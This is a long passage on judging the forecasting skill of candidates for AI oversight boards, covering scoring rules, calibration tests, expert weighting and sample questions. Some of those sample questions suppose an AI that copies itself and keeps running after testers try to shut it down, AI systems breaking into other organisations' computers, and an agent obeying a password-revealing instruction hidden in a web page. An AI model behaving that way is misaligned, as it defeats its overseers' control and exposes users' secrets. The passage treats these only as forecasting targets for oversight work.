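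Forecasters have also overestimated often enough to rule out simply guessing higher every time. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, the AI Digest respondents were too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and the Metaculus forecasters in the Open Philanthropy analysis overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back after six years at a survey in which 352 AI scientists had predicted dates for 32 milestones, and its broadest summary was that they had got the pace "just right".

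These results suggest that forecasters tend to expect benchmark scores to level off too soon, rather than that they are generally unable to forecast AI. A committee can look for this tendency in a candidate's record by comparing each forecast with the trend at the time, and by checking whether the candidate's errors after 2023 ran in the same direction as earlier ones. At least some superforecasters seem to be adjusting. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the estimate of AI's impact by 2040 among those on the institute's panel rose 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, about twice as much as the experts' estimate.

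## Choosing questions when the important answers come late

Most AI questions with known answers are about things that can be checked within a year or two, such as benchmark scores and revenue. An overseer's most important judgments are harder to score. A director who gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100 will retire long before anyone can grade the forecast. Some questions resolve only once, such as whether the first AI system able to run a research laboratory stays under its owners' control, and a single answer can't separate skill from luck. Others resolve only through the harm the overseer was supposed to prevent. A director who gives a 1% chance that a new model will help somebody start an epidemic would get a bad score only after the epidemic.

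Some questions never resolve. If a board delays a model by six months and nothing goes wrong, nobody can see what would have happened without the delay.

In *How feasible is long-range forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked at past forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. The forecasts were often too imprecise to judge, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check, for example because an agency might have stopped measuring the thing in question.

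A committee therefore needs substitutes for answers that will come too late. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend adding scores based on other forecasters' judgments to the usual scores based on outcomes. They acknowledge that the gains may be limited to planning one to five years ahead.

### Questions that resolve within a year or two

The simplest substitute for a distant event is an earlier, related one. Abaluck would validate his automated evaluators this way. For AI risk, the candidate events fall into four groups: what AI systems can do, what goes wrong with them, how AI companies behave, and what governments require.

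A useful example to follow is Metaculus' *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee*, which had a deadline of 1 January 2025. It resolved yes for OpenAI and no for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The question is close to an overseer's work and has a separate answer for each named company. A forecaster who gave OpenAI 70%, Anthropic 40% and Google DeepMind 20% would have a Brier score of about 0.10, compared with 0.25 for giving each 50%.

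It also shows how much the criteria have to specify. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so a grader needs to know whose board counts. A company might give the same duties to an existing committee with another name, and the criteria have to say whether that counts. A committee that exists on paper may never meet, so a correct forecast is better evidence that the candidate understands corporate governance than that they understand AI risk.

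Only 21 people forecast that question, while 128 have forecast whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. A score that compares a candidate with the crowd is less reliable when the crowd is as small as 21.

A committee writing its own questions in late 2026 might use these, all covering the calendar year 2027:

| Subject | Question | Resolution criteria |
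|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will METR report that an AI model copied itself to another computer and kept running after testers tried to shut it down? | METR must publish the finding in 2027 and state that no human helped with any step. Tests on simulated networks count. If METR publishes no such finding, for whatever reason, the answer is no. |
| Incidents | Will Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together disclose at least three incidents in which their AI systems entered another organisation's computers without permission? | The incidents must begin in 2027, and the company must confirm them in writing by 31 March 2028. Several break-ins during one test count as one incident. Attacks that a user requested don't count. |
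| Company conduct | Will the company release a new flagship model before publishing the results of its safety tests? (One answer each for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.) | A flagship is a model that the company calls its most capable. Release means that any adult in the United States can pay to use it. The results must cover biological and cyber risks. If the company releases no flagship, the question is void. |

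Each of these questions has a weakness that better wording won't remove. METR might not run the test, so a candidate who says 10% could be predicting that METR won't run it. The number of disclosed incidents depends on how hard companies look for them, so a careful company may report more than a careless one. A company can publish safety results on time and still have done the tests badly.

Companies' safety policies are often too vague to settle the more natural question of whether a company will break its own policy. Google DeepMind's framework has described security measures that the company "may" apply, and Anthropic has promised in its policy to make theft of its models by certain attackers "unlikely", without giving a number. If the committee still wants to ask about such promises, it can name three outside judges in advance and let a majority decide whether the company broke one. Candidates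 would then have to forecast the judges' ruling as well as the company's behavior.

Questions about regulation are usually easier to resolve, because laws are public. Metaculus forecasters have given a 44% chance that the US government will require security clearances for the people leading research at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028. Forecasting this well takes political judgment, which is useful on a board but is weak evidence that the candidate would recognise a dangerous model.

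The committee should also test its questions on a few informed people. If they all give the incident question 95%, it won't distinguish between candidates, and the committee should raise the threshold from three incidents to six or ten.

Benchmark questions are the easiest to write and grade, but they may be the least relevant to risk. A candidate could predict next year's mathematics scores exactly and have no idea whether the same models will resist being shut down. One way to check a question's relevance is to ask how much its answer would change an informed person's estimate of the risk.

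### Questions that would change people's minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such indicators by running an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Half of the 22 participants were concerned about AI and half were sceptical. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by people in the effective altruism movement, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

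The sceptics and the concerned group spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. The main question was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of the concerned group's drop was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

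The institute asked participants to look for *cruxes*, meaning short-term questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would do most to change each group's estimate for 2100. For at least half the people in each group, it found a question that was at least 5% to 10% as informative as being told outright whether the catastrophe would happen. It gives these examples of what a question of that strength looks like:

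| Participant | Risk estimate now | Chance of the indicator | Risk estimate if it happens | Risk estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptical | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The concerned participant's indicator would be good news, such as a breakthrough in alignment, and the sceptic's would be bad news. A committee can ask a candidate the same four questions about any indicator, and the answers should be arithmetically consistent. Here they are, since 20% of 6.2 plus 80% of 29.7 is 25. If a candidate's risk estimate would barely change however the indicator turned out, the candidate doesn't think the indicator bears on risk.

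One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as replicating by itself and avoiding shutdown. The first draft question above is a narrower version of this. Sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group would worry less if AI progressed for years without one. Questions about alignment research mattered more to the concerned group, while questions about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power mattered more to the sceptics. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which fill much of the existing forecasting record, were not strong cruxes for either group.

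The institute expects even the METR question's answer to remove only about 5% of the disagreement, narrowing the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Some arithmetic helps explain why the effect is so small. Suppose a concerned candidate puts the risk at 20% and the chance of the METR finding at 60%. The candidate's risk estimate would rise to 30% if METR reports the finding and fall to 5% if it doesn't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and the chance of the finding at 10% would move to 1% or 0.02%. The gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 5 if METR doesn't report the finding, but grow to 29 if it does, even though the sceptic's estimate would have risen eightfold. If both had given the finding the same chance, by their own reckoning the gap would on average stay the same, because each person's current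 estimate is the average of the two later ones, weighted by their probabilities. A committee that wants to learn which of two candidates is right should therefore choose indicators to which they give different probabilities, as well as ones they both consider relevant.

The groups disagreed mostly about timing. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Questions that resolve by 2030 can do little to settle whether this change will take 20 years or 400.

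The sample had only twenty-two people. The concerned participants were specialists and the sceptics mostly weren't, so it is hard to tell whether a crux appeals to people who worry about AI or to people who work on it. The participants also judged each crux separately, although several would probably happen together, and the institute doesn't know how much a combination would change anyone's mind.

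Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030, and the results may show that one group forecast the decade better. The institute leaves open how much that result should increase trust in the group's forecasts for 2100. The earlier tournament found no clear link between short-run accuracy and long-run estimates of risk, which is a reason to give the result little weight.

### Scores that don't wait for the outcome

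Intersubjective scoring compares a person's forecast with other people's, so the score is available immediately. In its simplest form, *proxy scoring*, the crowd's combined forecast stands in for the outcome. If a candidate forecasts p and the crowd forecasts c, the penalty is (p − c)². Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues developed the method in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* because ordinary scores arrive too late for many uses, such as giving more accurate forecasters extra weight when combining forecasts.

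Proxy scoring can be much faster than waiting because it removes the luck in the outcome. Detecting the candidate who says 90% when the true chance is 70% took 84 questions because each outcome is either 0 or 1, at least 30 percentage points from 70%. Suppose instead that the candidate is scored against crowd forecasts that are right on average and typically miss by 10 percentage points. The variance of the crowd's errors, 0.1² = 0.01, then replaces the variance of the outcome, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the formula gives 16 × 0.01 / 0.2², or four questions.

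All of this depends on the crowd being right on average. If the true chance is 70% and the crowd keeps saying 80%, a candidate who says 90% ties with an ideal forecaster who says 70%, since both are 10 points away from the crowd. If the crowd says 85%, the overconfident candidate beats the ideal forecaster. Candidates also lose the incentive to be honest, because someone who believes 30% but expects the crowd to say 10% will get the best expected score by saying 10%.

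The evidence that such scores pick out good forecasters is fairly encouraging. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviewed more than 40 possible signs of forecasting skill and sorted them into five categories, ranked roughly by how strongly they relate to accuracy. Past accuracy ranked first, followed by comparisons with the crowd, behaviour (such as how often people update their forecasts), psychological tests, and expertise (including education, publications and media appearances). *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* also suggests proxy scoring as a quicker way to spot capable people.

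Much of this research used geopolitical tournaments, where the crowd was usually accurate, but crowds have often been inaccurate on AI questions. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Proxy scoring against that group would have given a penalty of 0.23 to someone who said 50% and no penalty to someone who said 2.3%. Once AI reached that standard, the Brier penalty was 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.95 for the 2.3% forecast, so a committee that had relied on the proxy score for those three years would have preferred the less accurate forecaster.

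The choice of crowd can matter even more for forecasts of catastrophe. A candidate who says 20% matches the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, but that forecast is more than 150 times the sceptics' figure. The candidate's score would therefore depend on which group the committee chose as its standard. The score might still help to eliminate people whose forecasts are far from everyone's, but some of the people a committee most wants on a safety board see something that others have missed.

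### Predicting other forecasters

In *reciprocal scoring*, the organiser puts skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Scoring doesn't require knowing the outcome, so the questions can be about the next century, or about what would have happened if someone had made a different decision. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the teams expect the others to try for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

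Forecasters rewarded for matching each other could also settle on an answer that takes no effort. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three people forecasting how many will die in pandemics over the next century. They would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, and 500 million after serious modelling. If they win a prize for matching, all three could say zero and nobody would gain by changing their answer. But if everyone knows that one of them will always do the serious modelling, the others have to do it too, assuming that it leads everyone to the same number.

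They also consider a forecaster who knows something that the other group doesn't, and who would therefore score better by ignoring it. They propose using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for an obscure newspaper article, but probably not for an AI laboratory's secrets. A candidate who knows about an undisclosed safety incident would score better by forecasting as if it hadn't happened, and a committee wouldn't want a director to do that.

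Their first experiment tested whether the method makes people forecast accurately. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned each participant to be told that prizes would depend on closeness to the outcome, on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or on a lottery. A separate group of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

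| Group | People | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, no scoring | 433 | −0.34 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

The errors are in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. The two scored groups were almost equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used people's ranges as well as their central estimates, the group scored against outcomes did slightly better than the other scored group (−0.61 compared with −0.51).

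The experiment supports using reciprocal scoring to get people to try. It doesn't establish that the people with the best reciprocal scores are the best forecasters, which a committee would need to know before ranking candidates by those scores. The questions also resolved within four weeks and concerned familiar quantities, so it is unclear how well the result applies to a question about 2100.

Their second study, in the summer of 2020, used reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers can't be checked. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 pandemic policies would save if the government introduced it immediately. This wording matters because an ordinary conditional forecast mixes a policy's effects with the conditions that prompt it. Governments are more likely to require masks when deaths are high, so a forecaster could expect more deaths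 with a mask mandate while believing that masks save lives. Forecasts about AI regulation have the same problem, since a government is more likely to halt development after a serious accident. Asking about a rule that takes effect tomorrow, with everything else unchanged, avoids this problem.

The teams couldn't communicate but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. Later research supported some of the rankings, including the low places for contact tracing and for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to a three-week stay-at-home order, which the teams rated as the best single measure, although the version they considered was stricter than most real ones.

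Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy on the quantities that could be checked. The forecasters' median prediction was 280,000 American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were nearly 379,000 in 2020 and about 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The teams had access to the same published models and news, so they could easily make the same mistakes without communicating.

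Some participants also said what they thought others would say. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey, seven (37%) admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated that their reports differed from their true beliefs by 15% on average. This may be tolerable for a group estimate, but it makes it harder for a committee to find out what one person thinks.

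### What the expert panel was asked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this difficulty in the first report from its expert panel. One survey question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and the institute originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Yarrow Bouchard noticed that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030, not how probable each scenario was (*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, 2025).

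The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. The report's main text, its footnote and the survey itself described three different questions. Imagine a panellist who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel is fallible and leans slightly towards seeing progress as rapid. Say it would choose "rapid" with a 90% chance if progress really were rapid and 20% if it weren't, and that the same percentages describe how many members would choose it. This person's best answers would be:

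| Where it appeared | Question | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | What is the chance of rapid progress? | 23% |
| Footnote | What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| Survey | What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 36% |

The last two answers match only because the example uses the same percentages for both. The answer to the survey question also depends on the scoring. The institute uses squared errors, so the best answer is the average of the possible results. If it had used absolute errors, the best answer would have been 20%, because the panellist thinks progress probably won't be rapid.

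Nobody knows how many panellists worked this out. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. titotal thinks many people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, which would make the 23% an average of answers to different questions.

The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. It also argued that the panel is more trustworthy than any one member, so a stubborn panellist's prediction of the panel's vote is useful. titotal accepts that such questions are useful but doubts that one question can separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone could predict a 50% vote for "rapid"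 because they think rapid progress is as likely as not, or because they think the panellists will answer at random.

titotal would ask for both, with one question about the panellist's own probability of rapid progress and others about how the panel will vote. A nominating committee could do the same. The prediction about the panel would get a score in 2030. The candidate's own probability would not, but the difference between the two would show whether the candidate expects to disagree with other experts, and they could explain why at the interview.

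### Forecasts that reached 25 years ahead

There is a little direct evidence about long-range forecasting. In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his research for *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked people for probability forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of the 25-year forecasts could be scored in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report how accurate the forecasts were in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

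The researchers chose two subjects on which forecasters had a chance of success: whether particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and whether national borders would change. Nuclear status and borders change slowly, and experts know some of the warning signs. The researchers required that between 5% and 25% of cases in each subject change over 25 years, so that always predicting no change would sometimes be wrong. People counted as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and considered the topic central to their professional identity.

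Experts beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy declined on both subjects as forecasts looked further ahead, but faster on borders, where expertise hadn't helped even with short-range forecasts. The slower decline on proliferation gives a committee some reason to think that specialists who forecast better than outsiders over five years may keep part of their advantage over 25 years.

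The result is fragile, though. When the researchers rescored the forecasts under alternative histories, the experts' lead grew if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues also list small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule among the study's faults, and say it is surprising that they found anything worth writing up. In 1997 they also asked about nuclear war up to 100 years ahead, and those forecasts will finish resolving in 2097.

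The study also suggests a way to check long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. If the risk of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of it happening at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A candidate who gives a 10% chance of a serious AI accident in the next five years, and thinks the risk is constant, should therefore say 19% for ten years and 41% for 25. People tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates, and might instead say 10%, 12% and 15%. A candidate may have a good reason for such numbers, such as expecting safety to improve, but should be able to explain it. Consistent numbers can still be wrong, and Tetlock and colleagues note that two mistakes may cancel out, as when someone starts with too high a figure and then raises it too little for longer periods.

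How much of this applies to AI depends on the question. The question of which governments will be able to train the most advanced models in 2050 looks somewhat like nuclear proliferation, since the answer depends partly on access to scarce equipment and on national motives that change slowly. Model capabilities can change much faster. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 41% within a year. A study of slow-moving borders and weapons programmes therefore offers little guidance about who can forecast what models will be able to do in 2050.

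## Tests a candidate can take in one sitting

Even questions that resolve within a year are too slow for a committee that has to fill a seat next month. If a candidate has no forecasting record, the committee could set a test instead. Researchers have studied several that take an afternoon or less.

| Test | What the candidate does | When the committee gets the score |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge calibration test | Gives ranges for quantities such as city populations | The same day |
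| Seed questions | Gives ranges for quantities in the field they would oversee | The same day, or when the answers come out |
| Forecasting Proficiency Test | Solves reasoning problems and forecasts quantities such as prices | The same day for the problems, a month or more later for the forecasts |

### Setting a pass mark

A general-knowledge calibration test measures how well people judge the limits of their knowledge. The candidate gives a low and a high figure for each of, say, 20 quantities, such as the population of Toronto or the year of Shakespeare's birth. Each range should be wide enough that the candidate is 90% sure it contains the answer. People who know little about Toronto can still do well, because they can give a wide range.

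A well-calibrated candidate will capture 18 of the 20 answers on average, but luck will move the score up or down. If each range has a chance h of containing the answer, and the questions are independent, the chance of capturing exactly k answers is

C(20, k) × hᵏ × (1 − h)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 20. Adding up these chances gives the error rates for each pass mark.

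| Pass mark | Well-calibrated candidate fails | Candidate whose ranges hold 80% of answers passes | Candidate whose ranges hold 60% of answers passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.2% | 91% | 25% |
| 15 | 1.1% | 80% | 13% |
| 16 | 4.3% | 63% | 5% |
| 17 | 13% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 18 | 32% | 21% | 0.4% |

A pass mark of 16 works well against severe overconfidence, but most mildly overconfident candidates would still pass. These are candidates whose 90% ranges hold 80% of the answers, so they are wrong twice as often as they expect. The committee would need about 100 questions to catch them fairly reliably. With a pass mark of 86, it would fail 7% of well-calibrated candidates and pass 8% of the mildly overconfident ones.

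Hubbard Decision Research, which sells calibration training, gives its trainees similar targets. It tells them that a score below 14 probably means overconfidence and that calibrated people usually score between 17 and 19, according to Kelly and Mandel in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. By the arithmetic above, about a quarter of calibrated people would score outside that range on any one test.

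A bigger weakness is that the test ignores the width of the ranges. A candidate who answers "between zero and ten trillion" every time will capture all 20 answers. The committee couldn't reasonably fail anybody for a perfect score, since 12% of well-calibrated people would get one by luck. One participant in Kelly and Mandel's study repeatedly gave city populations above ten billion, more than the population of the Earth.

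### What training changes

People quickly learn to do better on these tests. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people complete 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments, with thorough feedback after each session. Almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks, but not to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern.

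*Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes how the learning might work. Someone who discovers that they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure starts saying 65% instead. This could help with any subject if feeling 80% sure goes with the same accuracy in all of them, but the person may need a different correction for AI than for geography.

Kelly and Mandel tested Hubbard's online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours and teaches people to check their confidence against an imaginary bet. Trainees choose whether they would rather win $1,000 if their answer is right or spin a wheel for the same prize, with a chance of winning equal to their stated confidence. If they prefer the wheel, they are less sure than they claimed.

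Before and after the course, the analysts gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities. The averages that Kelly and Mandel report imply that the ranges contained the true population roughly 40% of the time before the course and 75% after it. Someone who improved by that much would go from almost no chance of scoring at least 16 out of 20 to a 41% chance, without learning anything about cities. A pass may therefore show little more than that the candidate has taken a course.

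The analysts also judged 20 true-or-false statements, such as whether New York had more people than Tokyo, and said how sure they were of each answer. They were underconfident on these statements from the start, and the course made them more so. Across the two tests, their stated confidence was about 12 percentage points too low on average. Analysts who improved most on the ranges did not tend to improve on the statements.

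Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident in general but no better at judging what they knew. The course materials dwell on overconfidence, which may explain the drop in confidence. The study had no control group. The typical participant took the second test a day after finishing the course, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts.

Lower confidence does not always make an overseer safer. A director might have good grounds for estimating a 90% chance that a safeguard will fail, but training that instilled a habit of toning down strong claims could lower the estimate to 70%. If the board needs an estimate of 80% before it will delay a release, the training would have changed the decision for the worse.

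*Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested whether training on general knowledge carries over to a specialist's own subject. The 54 participants were current and recent petroleum engineering students in Australia. They answered general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, by giving ranges they were 80% sure contained the answer. About half then received a document explaining their own results and how to improve. In that group, the share of answers inside the ranges rose from 42% to 59% on a second general-knowledge test. On petroleum engineering questions the share was 50%, about the same as among participants who had received no feedback.

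The comparison could have missed some transfer because 72% of the group without feedback had already learned about calibration, compared with 40% of the group with feedback. Babadimas and colleagues accept that some of the skill may have carried over, but far from all of it. Their preferred explanation is that students didn't recognise the engineering questions as the same kind of problem.

Researchers are still working out which kinds of training help. In *Forecasting Training Survey*, Barker, Karger and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict how much different training modules would improve forecasting accuracy, as part of a study of the modules' effects. The short training in the Good Judgment Project improved real forecasts, but it covered more than calibration. The limited transfer is a reason for a committee to test candidates with questions about AI rather than city populations.

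### Cooke's classical model

A committee can use seed questions to test a candidate in one sitting. Risk analysts have used them for decades in the *classical model*, Roger Cooke's method for combining experts' estimates. Each expert answers seed questions from their own field, and those with better answers get more weight on the questions whose answers nobody can check. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the method as a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Analysts have also applied it to civil aviation safety and the earthquake resistance of utilities.

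For each seed question, the expert typically gives three figures. The true answer should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the highest. The figures divide the scale into four zones, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers over many questions. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, through luck alone, miss those proportions by at least as much as this expert did. If s is the share of the N answers that fell in a zone, and p is the share that should have, the size of the miss is

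2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

added up over the four zones. A standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom) converts this into an approximate probability.

On a test of ten seed questions, an expert scores 0.68 if one correct answer falls in the lowest zone, four in the next, five in the next and none in the highest. If the counts are two, three, three and two, the expert's 90% ranges have held only 60% of the correct answers, and the score is 0.10. The same proportions on 20 questions would give a score of 0.006, because bad luck is a much less plausible explanation on a longer test.

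The *information score* prevents experts from succeeding with absurdly wide ranges. It measures how far the expert's probabilities depart from an even spread over the whole scale, which runs slightly beyond the most extreme figures that anybody gave. If w is a zone's share of the scale, the score for one question is

Σ p ln(p / w)

On a scale from 0 to 100, with a middle figure of 50, a range of 10 to 90 scores 0.04, a range of 30 to 70 scores 0.55, and a range of 40 to 60 scores 1.15.

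An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. Suppose one expert scores 0.68 for calibration and 0.55 for information, and a more confident colleague scores 0.10 and 1.15. The products are about 0.37 and 0.12, so the first expert gets 76% of the weight. The method can also set a minimum calibration score, chosen to give the combined panel the best result, and give no weight to experts below it. A minimum of 0.2 would exclude the more confident colleague.

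Calibration usually affects this product far more than information does. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that calibration scores typically vary by a factor of around 10,000 among five experts answering ten seed questions. Even a twofold difference in information is large.

The classical model does not use the Brier score. Cooke objects that if someone gives a coin a 50% chance of heads on every toss, their average Brier score is 0.25 whether the coin lands heads 50 times in 100 or all 100 times. The classical model would treat 100 heads in a row as overwhelming evidence of bad calibration. A committee that splits the Brier score into its parts would also detect the bad calibration, because the whole 0.25 would count as miscalibration.

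### Do the weights work on new questions?

Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Their related paper on the same studies, *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Professional analysts had recruited these people for their expertise, so this is further evidence that credentials don't guarantee calibration.

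When the researchers scored each panel on the same seed questions that had set the weights, the weighted panel beat an equally weighted one in 32 of the 33 studies. This test favours the weighted panels, so the researchers then set the weights with about 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the panels on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted panels still won in 26 studies. If weighting made no difference, a result that good would come up about once in a thousand tries. But their average advantage shrank from 3.4 times the equally weighted panels' combined score to 1.4 times.

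On the new questions, the weighted panels were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, scoring about three quarters as high on calibration. They still scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative. That may suit an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but a board worried about rare disasters might prefer a wider range that is more likely to include the true value.

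Critics have had mixed results with a different check, which leaves out one seed question at a time and predicts it from the others. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting in a set of 28 studies but none in a set of 40.

Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against the weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads exactly half the time. The experts are equally wrong, so they get equal weight and the panel gives heads a 50% chance. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails. The first expert then gets four times the weight of the second, and the panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head has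 the reverse effect, so the panel gives every left-out result a 32% chance instead of 50%.

The reply is convincing about that check, but other doubts remain. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the main study in its favour, which measured success with the method's own scores. On a simpler measure, though, an earlier study by other researchers found that the weighted panel's middle estimate was closer to the truth in 74% of comparisons. The method also did badly in some studies. In one, named San Diego, equal weights did better no matter how many seed questions the researchers used to set the weights.

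The most important doubt is whether people who answer seed questions well also do better on the questions that matter. All of these checks used performance on one set of seed questions to predict performance on another, because nobody ever learns the answers to most of the questions analysts convene panels to answer.

A nominating committee has to judge individual experts as well as whether weighting helps a panel, and leaving out a single seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of invasive fish in Lake Erie, suggests that one or two seed questions may be enough to predict whether a weighted panel will beat an equally weighted one. Colson and Cooke advise caution about using so few questions because individual weights vary widely. In their data, the weights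 stabilized only when they were based on about 70% of a study's seed questions.

### Seed questions about AI

A committee choosing an AI overseer has an advantage over most examiners, because it can pay for tests and keep the results private until the candidates have answered. If the seat is on a company's board, it may also have access to unpublished company records. Its seed questions might include these:

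| Seed question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| In what percentage of 200 trials does a named AI agent obey an instruction hidden in a web page to reveal a password? | Trials that the committee commissions |
| A named model refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests. What percentage does it refuse after retraining on 100 examples of harmful answers? | An experiment that the committee commissions |
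| How many hours does a professional tester need to get past a named model's safeguards against biological misuse? | A test that the committee commissions |
| What percentage of the company's automated safety alerts last quarter were false alarms? | Company records |
| How many days did the company take to fix the most serious security flaw it found last year? | Company records |
| How many incidents will a named public database of AI failures add next month? | The database, a month later |

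The candidates would give low, middle and high figures for each question. Twenty questions would be much better than ten, as the drop from 0.10 to 0.006 in the example above shows. Everyone on the shortlist could answer the same set, which would spread the cost of the experiments. An internal candidate may already know the company's records, so a committee comparing insiders with outsiders should leave out questions based on those records. The committee would also have to supervise the test, since candidates could otherwise ask an AI system for help.

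Someone who has run such experiments should give narrower ranges than a lawyer or an economist, and will get a higher information score if the ranges contain the true values. But people who know a subject can also make their ranges too narrow. The Canadian analysts' ranges were slightly less likely to contain the populations of cities they knew well, and Kelly and Mandel suspect this was because those ranges were narrower.

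As with forecasting questions, the set should cover unrelated topics, so that one general belief, such as that all safeguards are weak, doesn't decide the whole score. Even a varied set measures judgment only about today's systems, not about whether a future model will deceive its testers.

### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities developed the Forecasting Proficiency Test to measure general forecasting skill rather than knowledge of one field. It combines reasoning tasks with forecasts of real events.

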